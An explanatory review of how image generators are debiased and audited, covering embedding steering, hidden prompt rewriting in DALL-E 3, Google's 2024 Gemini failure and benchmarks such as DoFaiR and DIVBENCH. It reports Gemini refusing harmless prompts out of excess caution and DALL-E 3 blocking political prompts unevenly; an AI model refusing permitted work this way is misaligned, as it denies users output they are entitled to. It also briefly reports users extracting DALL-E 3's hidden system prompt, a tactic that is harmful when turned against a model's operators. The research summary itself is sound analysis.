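With two sexes, the ¼ becomes ½. The batch of eight male and two female lawyers scores −0.42, while one with six men and four women scores −0.14. The reward applies to the batch as a whole, so the model has to learn from many batches which choices lead to variety. The reward is also noisy, because small batches rarely come out even. A model that produced the four tones with equal probability would still average about −0.2 on batches of sixteen images.

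On 100 test occupations, the distance from equal shares fell from 0.556 to 0.453. If the three less common tones were equally frequent, the most common tone would have fallen from about 73% of images to about 64%. This is a modest gain, although Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as greatly reduced.

They also found a trade-off between diversity and appeal. Training for varied skin tones lowered the predicted human preference score from 0.273 to 0.093. Training for preference alone raised that score to 0.783 but increased the distance from an equal distribution of skin tones from 0.567 to 0.659. Training for both, along with a third goal of drawing requested objects correctly, produced a preference score of 0.701 and a distance of 0.499. A company that tunes a generator only for what people like may therefore reduce diversity without intending to.

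### Adjusting the text as the image forms

Several newer methods leave the model unchanged. *FairImagen* (2025) alters the encoded prompt before generation. *FairGen* (2025) steers the image as it forms and can aim for any target distribution, but others must decide which one is fair. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (July 2026) introduced Text Embedding Steering, which keeps adjusting the encoded prompt during denoising.

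The program first makes a rough preview of every image in the batch. CLIP scores how male or female each preview looks, and the program splits the ranking in half. In the batch of lawyers, the five most male-looking images get "male" as their target and the other five get "female". Three of those other five show men, so the program pushes only those three towards women, and if all three pushes work, the batch has five women. But when a user requests a single picture, the program has nothing to rank. A product would then have to pick a target at random or keep track of earlier images.

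During denoising, the program adds a small change Δ*e* to the original encoding *e*₀:

*e* = *e*₀ + Δ*e*

Between 10% and 50% of the way through, it repeatedly estimates what the finished picture will look like and computes

loss = *a* × attribute loss + *b* × prompt loss + *c* × ‖Δ*e*‖²

The attribute loss falls as CLIP rates the picture closer to "a female person" than to "a male person", or the reverse if the target is male. The prompt loss keeps the person in the picture recognizable as a lawyer, and the last term keeps the change small. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each term counts. The program then moves Δ*e* a small step in the direction that reduces the total loss.

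The timing matters because a person's sex is largely determined early in generation, while later changes affect mostly details. But a single early push barely reduced an imbalance score, from 0.82 to 0.81. Repeated adjustments reduced it to 0.29, and an early push followed by repeated adjustments reduced it to 0.25.

The same paper compares many methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using six professions. The table includes LightFair, a 2025 method that corrects the text encoder. Lower is better in every column. The last column measures how unevenly images of men and women match the prompt.

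| Method | Imbalance by sex | Imbalance by race | Gap in prompt match between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.90 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.50 | 3.25 |
| Alignment loss (Shen) | 0.38 | 0.20 | 2.31 |
| LightFair | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Text Embedding Steering | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.88 |

Text Embedding Steering balanced the groups best, though LightFair had a much smaller gap in how well images matched the prompt. Text Embedding Steering also takes 37.3 seconds per image, compared with 3.2 for the original model. Shen's method needed about 48 hours of training on eight specialised processors, but generation afterwards needs no extra steering.

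The evidence on image quality is mixed. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Text Embedding Steering improved FID, a measure of distance from real photographs, from 259 to 226. But the reference photographs came from FairFace, which has a balanced mix of people, so balanced output may score better even if it is no more realistic. With the shorter prompt "a photo of a" plus the profession, FID worsened from 275 to 304. That comparison is doubtful because its baseline figures are identical to those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the original prompt. Both models date from 2022, and all the test prompts were neutral job titles, so the results are weak evidence about current generators or prompts that fix a person's sex.

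### When the prompt leaves no choice

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Overcorrection* that random steering may suit "CEO" but wrongly alters "pope". If the target is equal shares, a coin toss steers half of all images of popes towards showing women. Text Embedding Steering could have the same problem, since its ranking would assign "female" to half the batch even if every preview showed a man.

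The original Fair Diffusion design included a partial safeguard, a table of words that trigger the correction. A developer could leave "pope" out of the table. But a table that contains "senator" would also steer the prompt "a US senator in 1850", and Shen and colleagues note that the approach misses any job nobody thought to include.

A language model can instead be used to choose which attributes to steer for each prompt. In the 2025 version, the model repeatedly fills in a sex and an ancestry in a sentence about the face of whoever the prompt names, such as a pope. A majority vote across these answers determines which attributes are open, and the program steers only those. This reduced inappropriate changes in the team's tests, but the result still depends on the language model's information about the person or role.

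Corrections also need to be tested on prompts that state the person's sex. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tests its correction on both these and neutral prompts for 83 occupations.

Steering can also change more than the intended attribute. When Friedrich's team steered pictures of a woman towards different ethnicities, hairstyle and lip colour changed along with facial features. Steering could therefore balance how often each group appears while making the pictures more stereotyped. *Strike a POSE* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that naming a gender in the prompt can change other parts of the picture. It generates pairs of pictures from the same starting noise, changing only "man" to "woman" in the prompt, so any difference comes from that word. It then removes the differences that the user didn't request.

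### What balance costs

Strong steering can damage the picture or produce faces that the classifier mislabels. When Shen's team fine-tuned the network that removes the noise, skin texture sometimes got worse, and the model got better at making faces that the classifier labelled as one sex and people as the other. They recommend fine-tuning the text encoder or a short addition to the prompt instead. Training five artificial words placed before the prompt lowered the score for sex to 0.24, almost as low as the 0.23 from fine-tuning the text encoder.

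In August 2025, Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, examined how such trade-offs depend on a method's settings. They used one prompt, "The face of a nurse", and tried 50 combinations of settings for each of three systems, with 100 images per combination. The systems were Fair Diffusion, the FLUX generator, and DeCoDi, a correction method for SDXL. They measured how well the images matched the prompt with CLIP, and how even the groups were with normalised entropy:

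evenness = −Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ *P*(*x*) / log₂ *n*

*P*(*x*) is the share of group *x*, and *n* is the number of groups. The result is 0 if everyone belongs to one group and 1 if the shares are equal. For two sexes, a 90/10 split gives 0.47.

A setting is on the Pareto frontier if no other setting improves one measure without worsening the other. The table shows the default settings and selected points from the frontiers, with the split between the sexes that each evenness score implies.

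| System and setting | Prompt match | Evenness | Implied split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, default | 0.230 | 0.09 | 99/1 |
| Fair Diffusion, strength 3 | 0.235 | 0.701 | 81/19 |
| Fair Diffusion, strength 5 | 0.234 | 0.946 | 64/36 |
| SDXL, default | 0.236 | 0.06 | 99/1 |
| DeCoDi, best prompt match | 0.240 | 0.366 | 93/7 |
| DeCoDi, most even | 0.225 | 0.999 | 52/48 |
| FLUX, default | 0.225 | 0 | 100/0 |
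| FLUX, most even | 0.229 | 0.242 | 96/4 |

Every default in the table could be improved on both measures. For Fair Diffusion, raising the strength from 3 to 5 lowered prompt match by only 0.001 and increased the smaller group's share from about 19% to 36%. This sensitivity to strength may explain why Fair Diffusion did so badly in the 2026 comparison, since one poorly chosen strength can make the method look useless. DeCoDi lost more prompt match in reaching equal shares. By Bochernitsan and colleagues' own figures, only three of the six points on its frontier dominate the SDXL default, although they write that the whole frontier does. FLUX has no built-in correction, and changing its ordinary settings never brought it close to balance.

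The differences in prompt match are small, and picking the best of 50 settings on a single prompt is likely to overstate the winners' scores. Prompt match is also a poor measure of picture quality. DeCoDi had the best scores overall, but many of its images looked distorted or cartoonish. FLUX's pictures of nurses were much more convincing, but nearly all the nurses were the same sex. Bochernitsan's team suggest adding a measure of visual quality as a third axis.

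## Rewriting the user's prompt, and the Gemini failure of 2024

Steering works inside the model, so it requires access to the model's internals. Prompt rewriting changes only the text that goes in. A company can easily add it to almost any generator or remove it later, which makes it an attractive fix for a product already on sale.

### From the user's words to the picture

The best-documented case is DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT. ChatGPT's language model reads the user's request together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see, and then writes a longer prompt for the image model. OpenAI says this step is meant to add detail to vague requests, remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects in generic terms and give people specific attributes. OpenAI calls a prompt "grounded" if it is specific enough, and the system is supposed to add attributes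 only to prompts that aren't.

Users got ChatGPT to print the hidden instruction on attributes. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, quotes a rule to "always include always DESCENT and GENDER" for each person. According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, different accounts got the same text, which suggests that the model was copying a real instruction.

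In January 2025, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 the prompt "a family", which specifies nothing about the family's members (*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, 2026). The rewritten prompt described a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler.

A rule that assigns descent to each person separately can produce a plausible crowd but an unusual family. Suppose the language model chooses separately for each member of a family of five, with equal chances among five descents. The chance that the whole family shares one descent is (1/5)⁴, or 0.16%. Each descent would still make up about a fifth of all the people drawn, so an audit that counted individuals would not reveal the problem.

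The prompt "the US Founding Fathers" fixes both the sex and the race of the people shown, but its wording states only their sex. A language model that checks only the wording will treat race as unspecified and add a mix of races. To rewrite the prompt correctly, the model has to use information about the eighteenth century. The table compares four prompts.

| Prompt | Fixed by the words | Fixed by the facts | What happens if the check covers only the words |
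|---|---|---|---|
| a firefighter | nothing | nothing | Sex and race vary, as they should |
| a Black teacher in a classroom | race | nothing more | Sex varies, as it should |
| the US Founding Fathers | sex | race | Race varies, which is wrong |
| a pope | nothing | sex | Sex varies, which is wrong |

### OpenAI's versions of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI first announced such an intervention for DALL-E 2 in July 2022. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI said it applied the technique when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, giving "firefighter" as an example. Read literally, that condition depends only on the prompt's wording, so "a pope" would also meet it.

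The stated aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately, which is a descriptive target. The evidence given was that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. If that compares the share of users who said so before and after the change, the earlier share was at most about 8%, but the later one could be anything from a few per cent to 100%. Images can also look diverse and still be far from the world's mix. The figure doesn't show how close DALL-E 2 came to its target, or whether it overshot.

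OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level". Users tried to find out more with unfinished prompts such as "a person holding a sign that says". If the system added a word like "female" at the end, the model might draw it on the sign. In a 2022 press report in the AI Incident Database, Berkeley researcher Jamie Simon said the stray text in some images was surprising because coherent words rarely appear unless they are in the prompt. This is decent evidence that OpenAI was adding words, but it doesn't show how often or by what rule.

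OpenAI disclosed more about DALL-E 3 in 2023. An early trial had produced people who were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts to describe a wider range of people. According to its system card, the policy applies to groups whose makeup the prompt doesn't specify. That may help explain why Baum and Villasenor saw "a diverse group" added to a prompt about rich people but no similar phrase added to "a successful person".

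By then the target had become too vague to measure overshoot against. The card refers to a broad range of identities and experiences rather than the world's population, and warns that the results may not match "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

OpenAI also tested whether the language model changed the right prompts and which races and sexes it added. The scores below combine several such checks and are meaningful only in comparison with one another.

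| Hidden instruction | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| After tuning | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Tuning the instruction raised the score by 3.2 points without a second rewrite, and adding a second language model to rewrite the prompt again raised it by another 11.3 or 13.1 points, depending on the model. OpenAI knew that the second rewrite made the system follow the company's guidelines better, but it launched with the tuned instruction alone, which scored 64.0, because a second rewrite would have made the product slower and more complex.

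The card describes several errors. One prompt asked for tiny potato kings in a palace made of potatoes, and the rewritten version placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. In another test, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the blurred scenery behind him as well as his face. Added words can also affect the wrong person. In a prompt about a woman playing the violin beside a guitarist, describing the guitarist as "Asian" tended to make the violinist look Asian too, but describing him as "African" did not change her in the same way. So even if a rewriter assigns attributes carefully to each person, the picture can show a different mix.

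### Gemini in February 2024

Google added pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were posting historically inaccurate results. Requests for German soldiers of 1943 returned Black and Asian people in uniform, requests for a pope returned women, and requests for US senators of the 1800s returned Black and Native American women. Users also reported that Gemini refused requests to draw white people but accepted similar requests for other groups. Google paused the generation of all pictures of people on 22 February.

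The images of soldiers caused the most offence, and they also hid the racism of the regime the real soldiers served. The images of senators show that writing a correct exception requires detailed historical knowledge. No woman sat in the Senate until 1922, but two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, entered it in the 1870s. A rule that made every nineteenth-century senator a white man would have fixed most of the error but wrongly excluded Revels and Bruce.

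A day after the pause, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, which gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. The first cause accounts for the soldiers and senators, and the second for the refusals.

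Raghavan also said that someone who asks Gemini for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably wants to see more than one ethnicity, but that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce exactly that. Gemini didn't apply this standard, which most of Google's critics would have accepted.

Many outside observers inferred that Google had inserted words about diversity into users' prompts, as OpenAI had done. The inference is plausible, since a check that looks only at a prompt's wording would produce these mistakes. But Raghavan wrote of "tuning", which could also mean further training of the model, and did not mention rewriting. Urman and colleagues recorded Google rewriting prompts for Imagen 4 in March 2026, but that doesn't establish whether the company did so two years earlier.

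Others inferred that Google wanted to leave white people out. Raghavan denied that Google had meant Gemini to refuse to draw any group. A general rule with no exceptions would be enough to explain the historical pictures, though the pictures can't prove or rule out such an intention.

Meta's image tool drew the same criticism for its images of the Founding Fathers. Its errors in Wiegand and colleagues' medical test suggest that the problem may have extended beyond historical images.

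Raghavan had promised extensive testing before Gemini generated images of people again. The feature returned at the end of August 2024, about six months after the pause, with the newer Imagen 3 model. At first it was available only to paying users who wrote in English. By then researchers were building benchmarks for such errors, and the incident later became an example in US policy on AI.

### When every image gets the same instruction

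Even a company that added diversity only to open prompts would still have to turn a word like "diverse" into a distribution of people, and that often fails. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested five models: DALL-E 3, Imagen 4, FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo and Grok-2 Image. They asked for CEOs, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes, first with a neutral prompt and then with one that asked for diversity. The researchers wrote the diversity wording themselves, so the study tested how models respond to such wording, not how any company's hidden instruction performs. Each model made ten images for each job and prompt, and at least two people labelled each image.

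Some of the shifts went from one extreme to the other.

| Model and job | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo, nurse | 100% White | 100% Black |
| SDXL Turbo, teacher | 100% White | 100% Asian |
| Imagen 4, CEO | 100% White | 89% Asian, 11% Black |
| Grok-2, software engineer | 0% women | 100% women |
| DALL-E 3, CEO | 80% Asian, 10% Black, 10% White | 40% Asian, 20% Black, 40% White |

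If the target was equal shares of the three racial groups, the correction brought SDXL Turbo's nurses no closer to it. They went from all White to all Black, and the total variation distance from equal shares was 0.67 both times. The same instruction produced the most balanced result in the table when it spread DALL-E 3's CEOs across racial groups, but it also raised the share of women among them from 70% to 100%.

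Small changes in this study mean little, because ten images is a small sample and the percentages leave out people who didn't fit the three racial labels. The complete reversals are harder to attribute to chance, since a model that picked among the three groups at random would produce ten Black nurses in a row about once in 59,000 attempts.

A likely reason for the reversals is that the model draws each picture separately. It has no record of the other nine, so it can't follow a picture of a Black nurse with an Asian or White one to add variety. If the most obvious way to make one picture of a nurse "diverse" is to show a Black woman, the model may do so every time. A rewriter that writes a new prompt for each picture can have the same problem.

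How people write captions may add to the effect. *Who Defines Fairness?* reports that models respond more strongly to words for dark skin than to words for light skin. Captions seldom mention light skin when it is the expected case, so models learn little from "light skin", while "dark skin" appears more often. Seshadri and colleagues found the same habit in captions that mention sex. A rewriter that uses "light skin" and "dark skin" equally often could therefore still produce too many images of dark-skinned people.

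### Letting the user set the target

*Who Defines Fairness?*, from April 2026, calls its system of user-chosen targets target-based prompting. The method replaces the vague instruction with a count. If the user wants real-world shares, a language model looks for statistics on the job and returns them with its sources and a confidence score. The program then divides the images among the groups:

*N*ᵢ ≈ *q*ᵢ × *N*

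*N* is the number of images, *q*ᵢ is the target share of group *i*, and *N*ᵢ is the number of images whose prompt names that group. In the paper's example for doctors, the language model returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. For 50 images, rounding gives 28, 10, 3 and 10, which adds up to 51, so the program has to drop one. For four images, it gives two White doctors, one Asian, one from another group and no Black doctors, so this method, too, leaves small groups out of small sets.

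Dividing the images up in advance avoids the chance variation that comes from choosing at random for each image. The system also saves the target, the sources and the rewritten prompts, so anyone who disagrees with the target can see what it was.

The paper compares methods with an alignment error:

alignment error = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the observed share of group *i*. The groups are light, medium and dark skin, each with a target share of one third, so an output with only one skin tone would score 0.67. The test covered 30 jobs of high, moderate and low status on one version of Stable Diffusion. EntiGen is an older method that adds fixed wording to the prompt, and ITI-GEN learns what to add from reference pictures.

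| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| Target-based prompting | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

EntiGen and ITI-GEN, which were designed to balance the output, left it further from equal shares than no correction at all. With EntiGen, 77.9% of the people in high-status jobs and 92.9% of those in low-status jobs had dark skin, a large overshoot of the 33.3% target.

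Target-based prompting did best overall. Its largest remaining error was in low-status jobs, where the model already drew many dark-skinned people. This is consistent with requests for light skin having only a weak effect. The method also reduced the average error on three other generators, from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo, from 0.039 to 0.012 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 0.029 to 0.007 on DALL-E 2.

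These results support the method for equal shares of skin tone but give much less evidence for its other options. Job statistics are usually broken down by race, while the test measured skin tone, and the two don't correspond closely enough to check one against the other. The paper therefore can't show that a user who asks for the real racial mix of US doctors gets it. It also didn't test whether naming a group changes the clothes or setting. The paper acknowledges that a user could set a target that excludes a group.

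None of the 36 prompts was historical. In principle the method could handle the Founding Fathers well, since a language model that looks up who they were would return a target of 100% white. Obscure cases are riskier, because the system falls back on equal shares across six skin types when the language model finds no reliable statistics. It might then treat a request for the crew of a little-known medieval ship like the prompt "a smiling person", which would repeat Gemini's error.

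### Stereotypes that come from the rewriting

Rewriting can also add stereotypes to a prompt that had none. Urman and colleagues built a test called WORLDVIEW to look for them. They wrote 280 English prompts for everyday scenes, twenty in each of 14 areas such as housing, work and politics. Each prompt appears once without a country and once for each of 31 language-place pairs, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. That makes 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

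They sent the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026, and collected the rewritten versions. For each place they measured how far the rewritten prompt was in meaning from the rewritten version without a country:

markedness = 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*_c)

*e*₀ and *e*_c are vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent the meanings of the two texts, and their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction. The United States scored lowest on all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finnish-language prompts for Finland reached 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. So when a user names no country, the rewriting produces something close to an American scene.

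A high score isn't a fault in itself, because a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. The second measure looks for a small stock of words that the language model adds whatever the topic:

flattening = ½ × (prevalence + spread)

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the added vocabulary is distinctive and 90% of the prompts contain at least one of those ten words, the place scores 0.55. The highest score Urman and colleagues mention is also 0.55, for Finland in Swedish on GPT Image. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages on every system.

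The words are mostly clichés. Finland gets snow, pine and birch, even in prompts about advertising or politics. Switzerland gets chalets and fondue, Egypt gets pyramids and hieroglyphs, and Mexico gets sombreros and mariachi bands. A request to DALL-E 3 for an opposition politician in Australia produced an image with the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in the foreground.

To test whether the rewriting causes stereotyped pictures, the team gave both the original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten versions to two generators that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. Any bias in the generator was therefore the same for both versions, and only the text differed. Another model described the pictures, and the team applied the same measures to the descriptions.

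Rewriting the prompts raised the average flattening score from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 on FLUX.2-dev. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only after rewriting, as did cobblestones and pubs for the British ones. India was a partial exception because the generators already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, though rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

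This is good evidence that rewriting was a cause, but it comes from a narrow part of the audit. The main comparison covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Australia, with a smaller follow-up on Switzerland. It used one system's rewrites with other companies' generators. The rewritten prompts were also more detailed than the originals, and the team did not test equally detailed prompts without the clichés. Across the three commercial systems, between 33% and 46% of the pictures' distinctive content, on average, was already distinctive in the rewritten prompts, so more than half came from something other than the rewriting.

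WORLDVIEW measured national stereotypes and did not count sex or race, but the same comparison could show whether rewriting makes nurses female or criminals dark-skinned. In one published example, Imagen 4 rewrote the baseline prompt "a couple" as a man with short dark hair and a woman with long brown hair, embracing on a beach at sunset. The rewriting specified the sexes, which the user had left open, and this is under-diversification if it happens regularly.

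The audit also found uneven refusals, a fault related to Gemini's over-caution. DALL-E 3 blocked 72% of the political prompts about mainland China and fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose now

OpenAI published its fullest figures on representation in March 2025, with the image generator built into GPT-4o. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares this generator with DALL-E 3 on prompts that don't specify sex or race. The last row covers prompts such as "The founding fathers", which also leave these out but have an expected answer.

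| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of one person | 86% | 79% |
| White people, in pictures of one person | 90% | 67% |
| Men, in pictures of groups | 61% | 56% |
| White people, in pictures of groups | 81% | 64% |
| Match with expected attributes | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o showed a wider range of people than DALL-E 3 on open prompts and made fewer mistakes on fixed ones, so the two aims don't have to conflict. DALL-E 3's 92% on fixed prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a generator that draws nearly everyone as white will get the Founding Fathers right by default. GPT-4o's 97% is harder to explain that way. But GPT-4o's pictures for open prompts still often lacked variety. OpenAI made 20 pictures for each prompt, and for 54% of the prompts for one person, all of GPT-4o's pictures showed the same sex.

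The DALL-E 3 figures also depend heavily on the prompts. Raza and colleagues found that DALL-E 3's pictures of all five jobs showed mostly Asian people, even with neutral wording, whereas OpenAI found that 7% of the people in pictures of individuals were East Asian. Hidden rewriting may have contributed to either result.

The addendum says that there is no single correct balance, and that OpenAI's long-term goal is for open prompts to produce people who fit the user's location. This is OpenAI's third position in three years, after the world's population in 2022 and no particular population in 2023. If OpenAI does this, the same prompt would have a different target distribution in Lagos than in Oslo.

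The company's 2026 documents contain no comparable figures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a thinking mode that searches the web and turns a basic prompt into a "well-researched" picture. This could improve historical accuracy, but the card doesn't test whether it does. The tests in that card and in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* cover sexual, violent and other prohibited content. Neither card reports how often men, women or different racial groups appear.

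Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists "historically accurate scenes" among the model's uses and factual accuracy among its remaining weaknesses. It reports scores for how much people like the pictures, how well the model edits them and whether its infographics are correct, but none for the kind of request that led Google to suspend Gemini's generation of images of people in 2024.

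Prompt rewriting continues. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, says that the main language model automatically revises each prompt "for improved performance" and doesn't mention diversity as a purpose. Balestrio's bare prompts still produced almost only white people on both companies' generators, so any rewriting there did little to vary race.

Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface can read the rewritten prompt, but people who use the chat products usually can't, according to Urman and colleagues. They had also planned to audit xAI's generator, but around March 2026, before they could start, xAI stopped showing developers the rewritten prompts, although its system still rewrites them.

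## How over-correction is measured

A test for over-correction needs both prompts with a fixed answer and open-ended prompts, and someone has to decide which are which. Researchers have built several such tests since Google's trouble with Gemini in 2024. The tests differ mainly in where they get the right answers.

### Checking images against history

The first was DoFaiR (Demographic Factuality Representation), which a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. It lists 756 groups of people who took part in historical events. For 600 of them, it gives which racial groups were present and which was most common. For the other 156, it gives the same information about sex.

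The language model GPT-4o did most of the compiling. The team asked it for famous events, from a given period and region, in which most people belonged to a given group, and for three sets of participants in each event. A program then searched Wikipedia for passages about those participants, and GPT-4o filled in the labels from those passages. Two people checked 130 entries and judged 92.5% of the race labels and 94.2% of the sex labels correct.

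To run the test, the team asks a generator for the faces of representative people from one of these groups. FairFace, a classifier trained on about 108,000 photographs of faces, then assigns each face one of seven racial groups and one of two sexes. With *n* as the number of possible labels (seven for race, two for sex), the main scores for an image are

dominant-group accuracy = groups correctly marked as most common or not / *n*

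groups-present accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly absent) / *n*

diversity divergence = (groups shown − groups really present) / *n*

The team also uses an F1 score, which penalises groups wrongly included and groups wrongly left out:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly included + wrongly left out)

It calculates this separately for the groups in the picture and the groups absent from it, then combines the two results. The table shows all four scores for three imaginary pictures of the Founding Fathers, using a plain average for F1.

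| People in the picture | Dominant-group accuracy | Groups-present accuracy | Divergence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All White | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mostly White, one Black, one Middle Eastern | 100% | 71% | +29% | 0.65 |
| All Black | 71% | 71% | 0 | 0.42 |

The picture with no white people gets 71% on both accuracy scores, because five of the seven groups are correctly absent. Its divergence is zero, the best possible score, because it shows the right number of groups, one, even though it is the wrong group. It scores below the mixed picture on dominant-group accuracy and F1, but the same on groups-present accuracy. An accuracy of 70% on DoFaiR is therefore a much worse result than it sounds.

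### What a diversity prompt did to DALL-E 3

The team tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, first with the plain prompt and then with wording that asked for diversity. The table shows DALL-E 3's results for race with "from diverse racial groups" added to the prompt. The last column converts the divergence into a number of groups. In the lower three rows, the diversity wording is the same, but GPT-4o prepared the prompt first.

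| Prompt | Dominant-group accuracy | Groups-present accuracy | Surplus groups per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity wording | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| with step-by-step reasoning | 77.9% | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| with facts GPT-4o recalls | 80.0% | 66.1% | 1.5 |
| with facts from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The diversity wording cut DALL-E 3's groups-present accuracy by about eight points. The model got about 2.5 of the seven racial labels wrong per image with the plain prompt and 3.0 with the diversity wording. A second wording, which said that anyone could belong to the group whatever their race, had nearly the same effect. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one wording and 58.6% with the other.

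Images from the plain prompt were already often wrong. One possible reason is that OpenAI rewrites prompts for DALL-E 3, so the baseline may have already included a diversity intervention. But Stable Diffusion 2.0 has no such step and its baseline was slightly worse, so rewriting can't fully explain the errors. Misread faces probably account for some of them.

The averages also combine many cases that moved in opposite directions. After the team added the diversity wording, 54.7% of DALL-E 3's race cases showed more groups and 26.3% showed fewer. In 34.9% of all race cases, the picture gained groups and lost accuracy. In about another 20%, it gained groups without losing accuracy, so some of the added diversity was historically correct. This can happen when the real participants were a mixed group and the plain prompt had left some of them out.

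The results for sex are less reliable. With the wording "from diverse gender groups", the figures for Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 are identical to two decimal places on all four scores. This is unlikely to happen by chance, so one row is probably a copying error. The identical figures appear in both the preprint and the published version, and neither row is safe to cite until the team corrects the error.

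The paper's headline figure, an average increase in divergence of 181.66% from diversity wording, partly depends on that row. It is the average of a 57% rise for race and a 307% rise for sex, both for DALL-E 3, so 57% is a better summary for race. The rise for sex is so large partly because the baseline was only 5.2%. The second wording, which has no duplicate row, raised it to 21.1%, so the direction of the effect is probably right.

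### Looking up the facts first

The same team proposed a remedy called Fact-Augmented Intervention. Before the prompt reaches the generator, GPT-4o generates a description of who was present at the event, from memory or from Wikipedia passages, and writes an instruction based on it.

One example request was for a picture of the negotiators of the Anglo-Siamese Treaty of 1909, with diverse genders. When the team only told GPT-4o to think step by step, it correctly identified the negotiators as men, but treated the request for diversity as a reason to depart from history and planned a picture that included a woman diplomat in period dress. When the team gave it the Wikipedia passages, it identified the two signatories, Devawongse Varopakarn and Ralph Paget, and its instruction specified two men at a table.

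With retrieved facts, groups-present accuracy for race rose from 56.6% to 68.6%, also above the plain prompt's 64.9%. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the method because the program searched Wikipedia with the same kind of queries the team had used to make the answer key, and GPT-4o interpreted the passages both times. If Wikipedia is wrong about an event, or GPT-4o misreads the article, the method and the answer key are likely to share the mistake. A fairer test would use labels compiled independently by historians.

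Even when given the facts, DALL-E 3 got an average of 2.2 of the seven labels wrong per image. The method didn't work with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which failed to produce meaningful pictures from the longer prompts.

### Open and fixed prompts in one score

DoFaiR covers only historical events, so it doesn't test whether a generator that depicts them accurately also draws a varied set of CEOs. DIVBENCH, which Friedrich and colleagues published in 2025, tests both accuracy and variety. It has 60 prompts, of which 20 are open ("farmer", "software developer"), 20 have a fixed sex ("pope", "actress") and 20 have a fixed race ("samurai", "Maasai person"). In some prompts, the meaning of the word determines the fixed attribute. In others, an institution's rules or the record of who has held a position determines it.

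For each prompt, the team lists the labels that should appear and compares them with the labels that a classifier finds in the images:

precision = correct labels / labels found

recall = correct labels / labels that should appear

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low precision indicates over-diversification, and low recall indicates under-diversification. For "pope", the only correct sex is male. If the images show both men and women, one of the two labels found is correct, so precision is 1/2. Recall is 1 because the one expected label appears. For "CEO", both sexes should appear. If the images show only men, precision is 1 because the only label found is correct, but recall is 1/2 because one of the two expected labels is missing.

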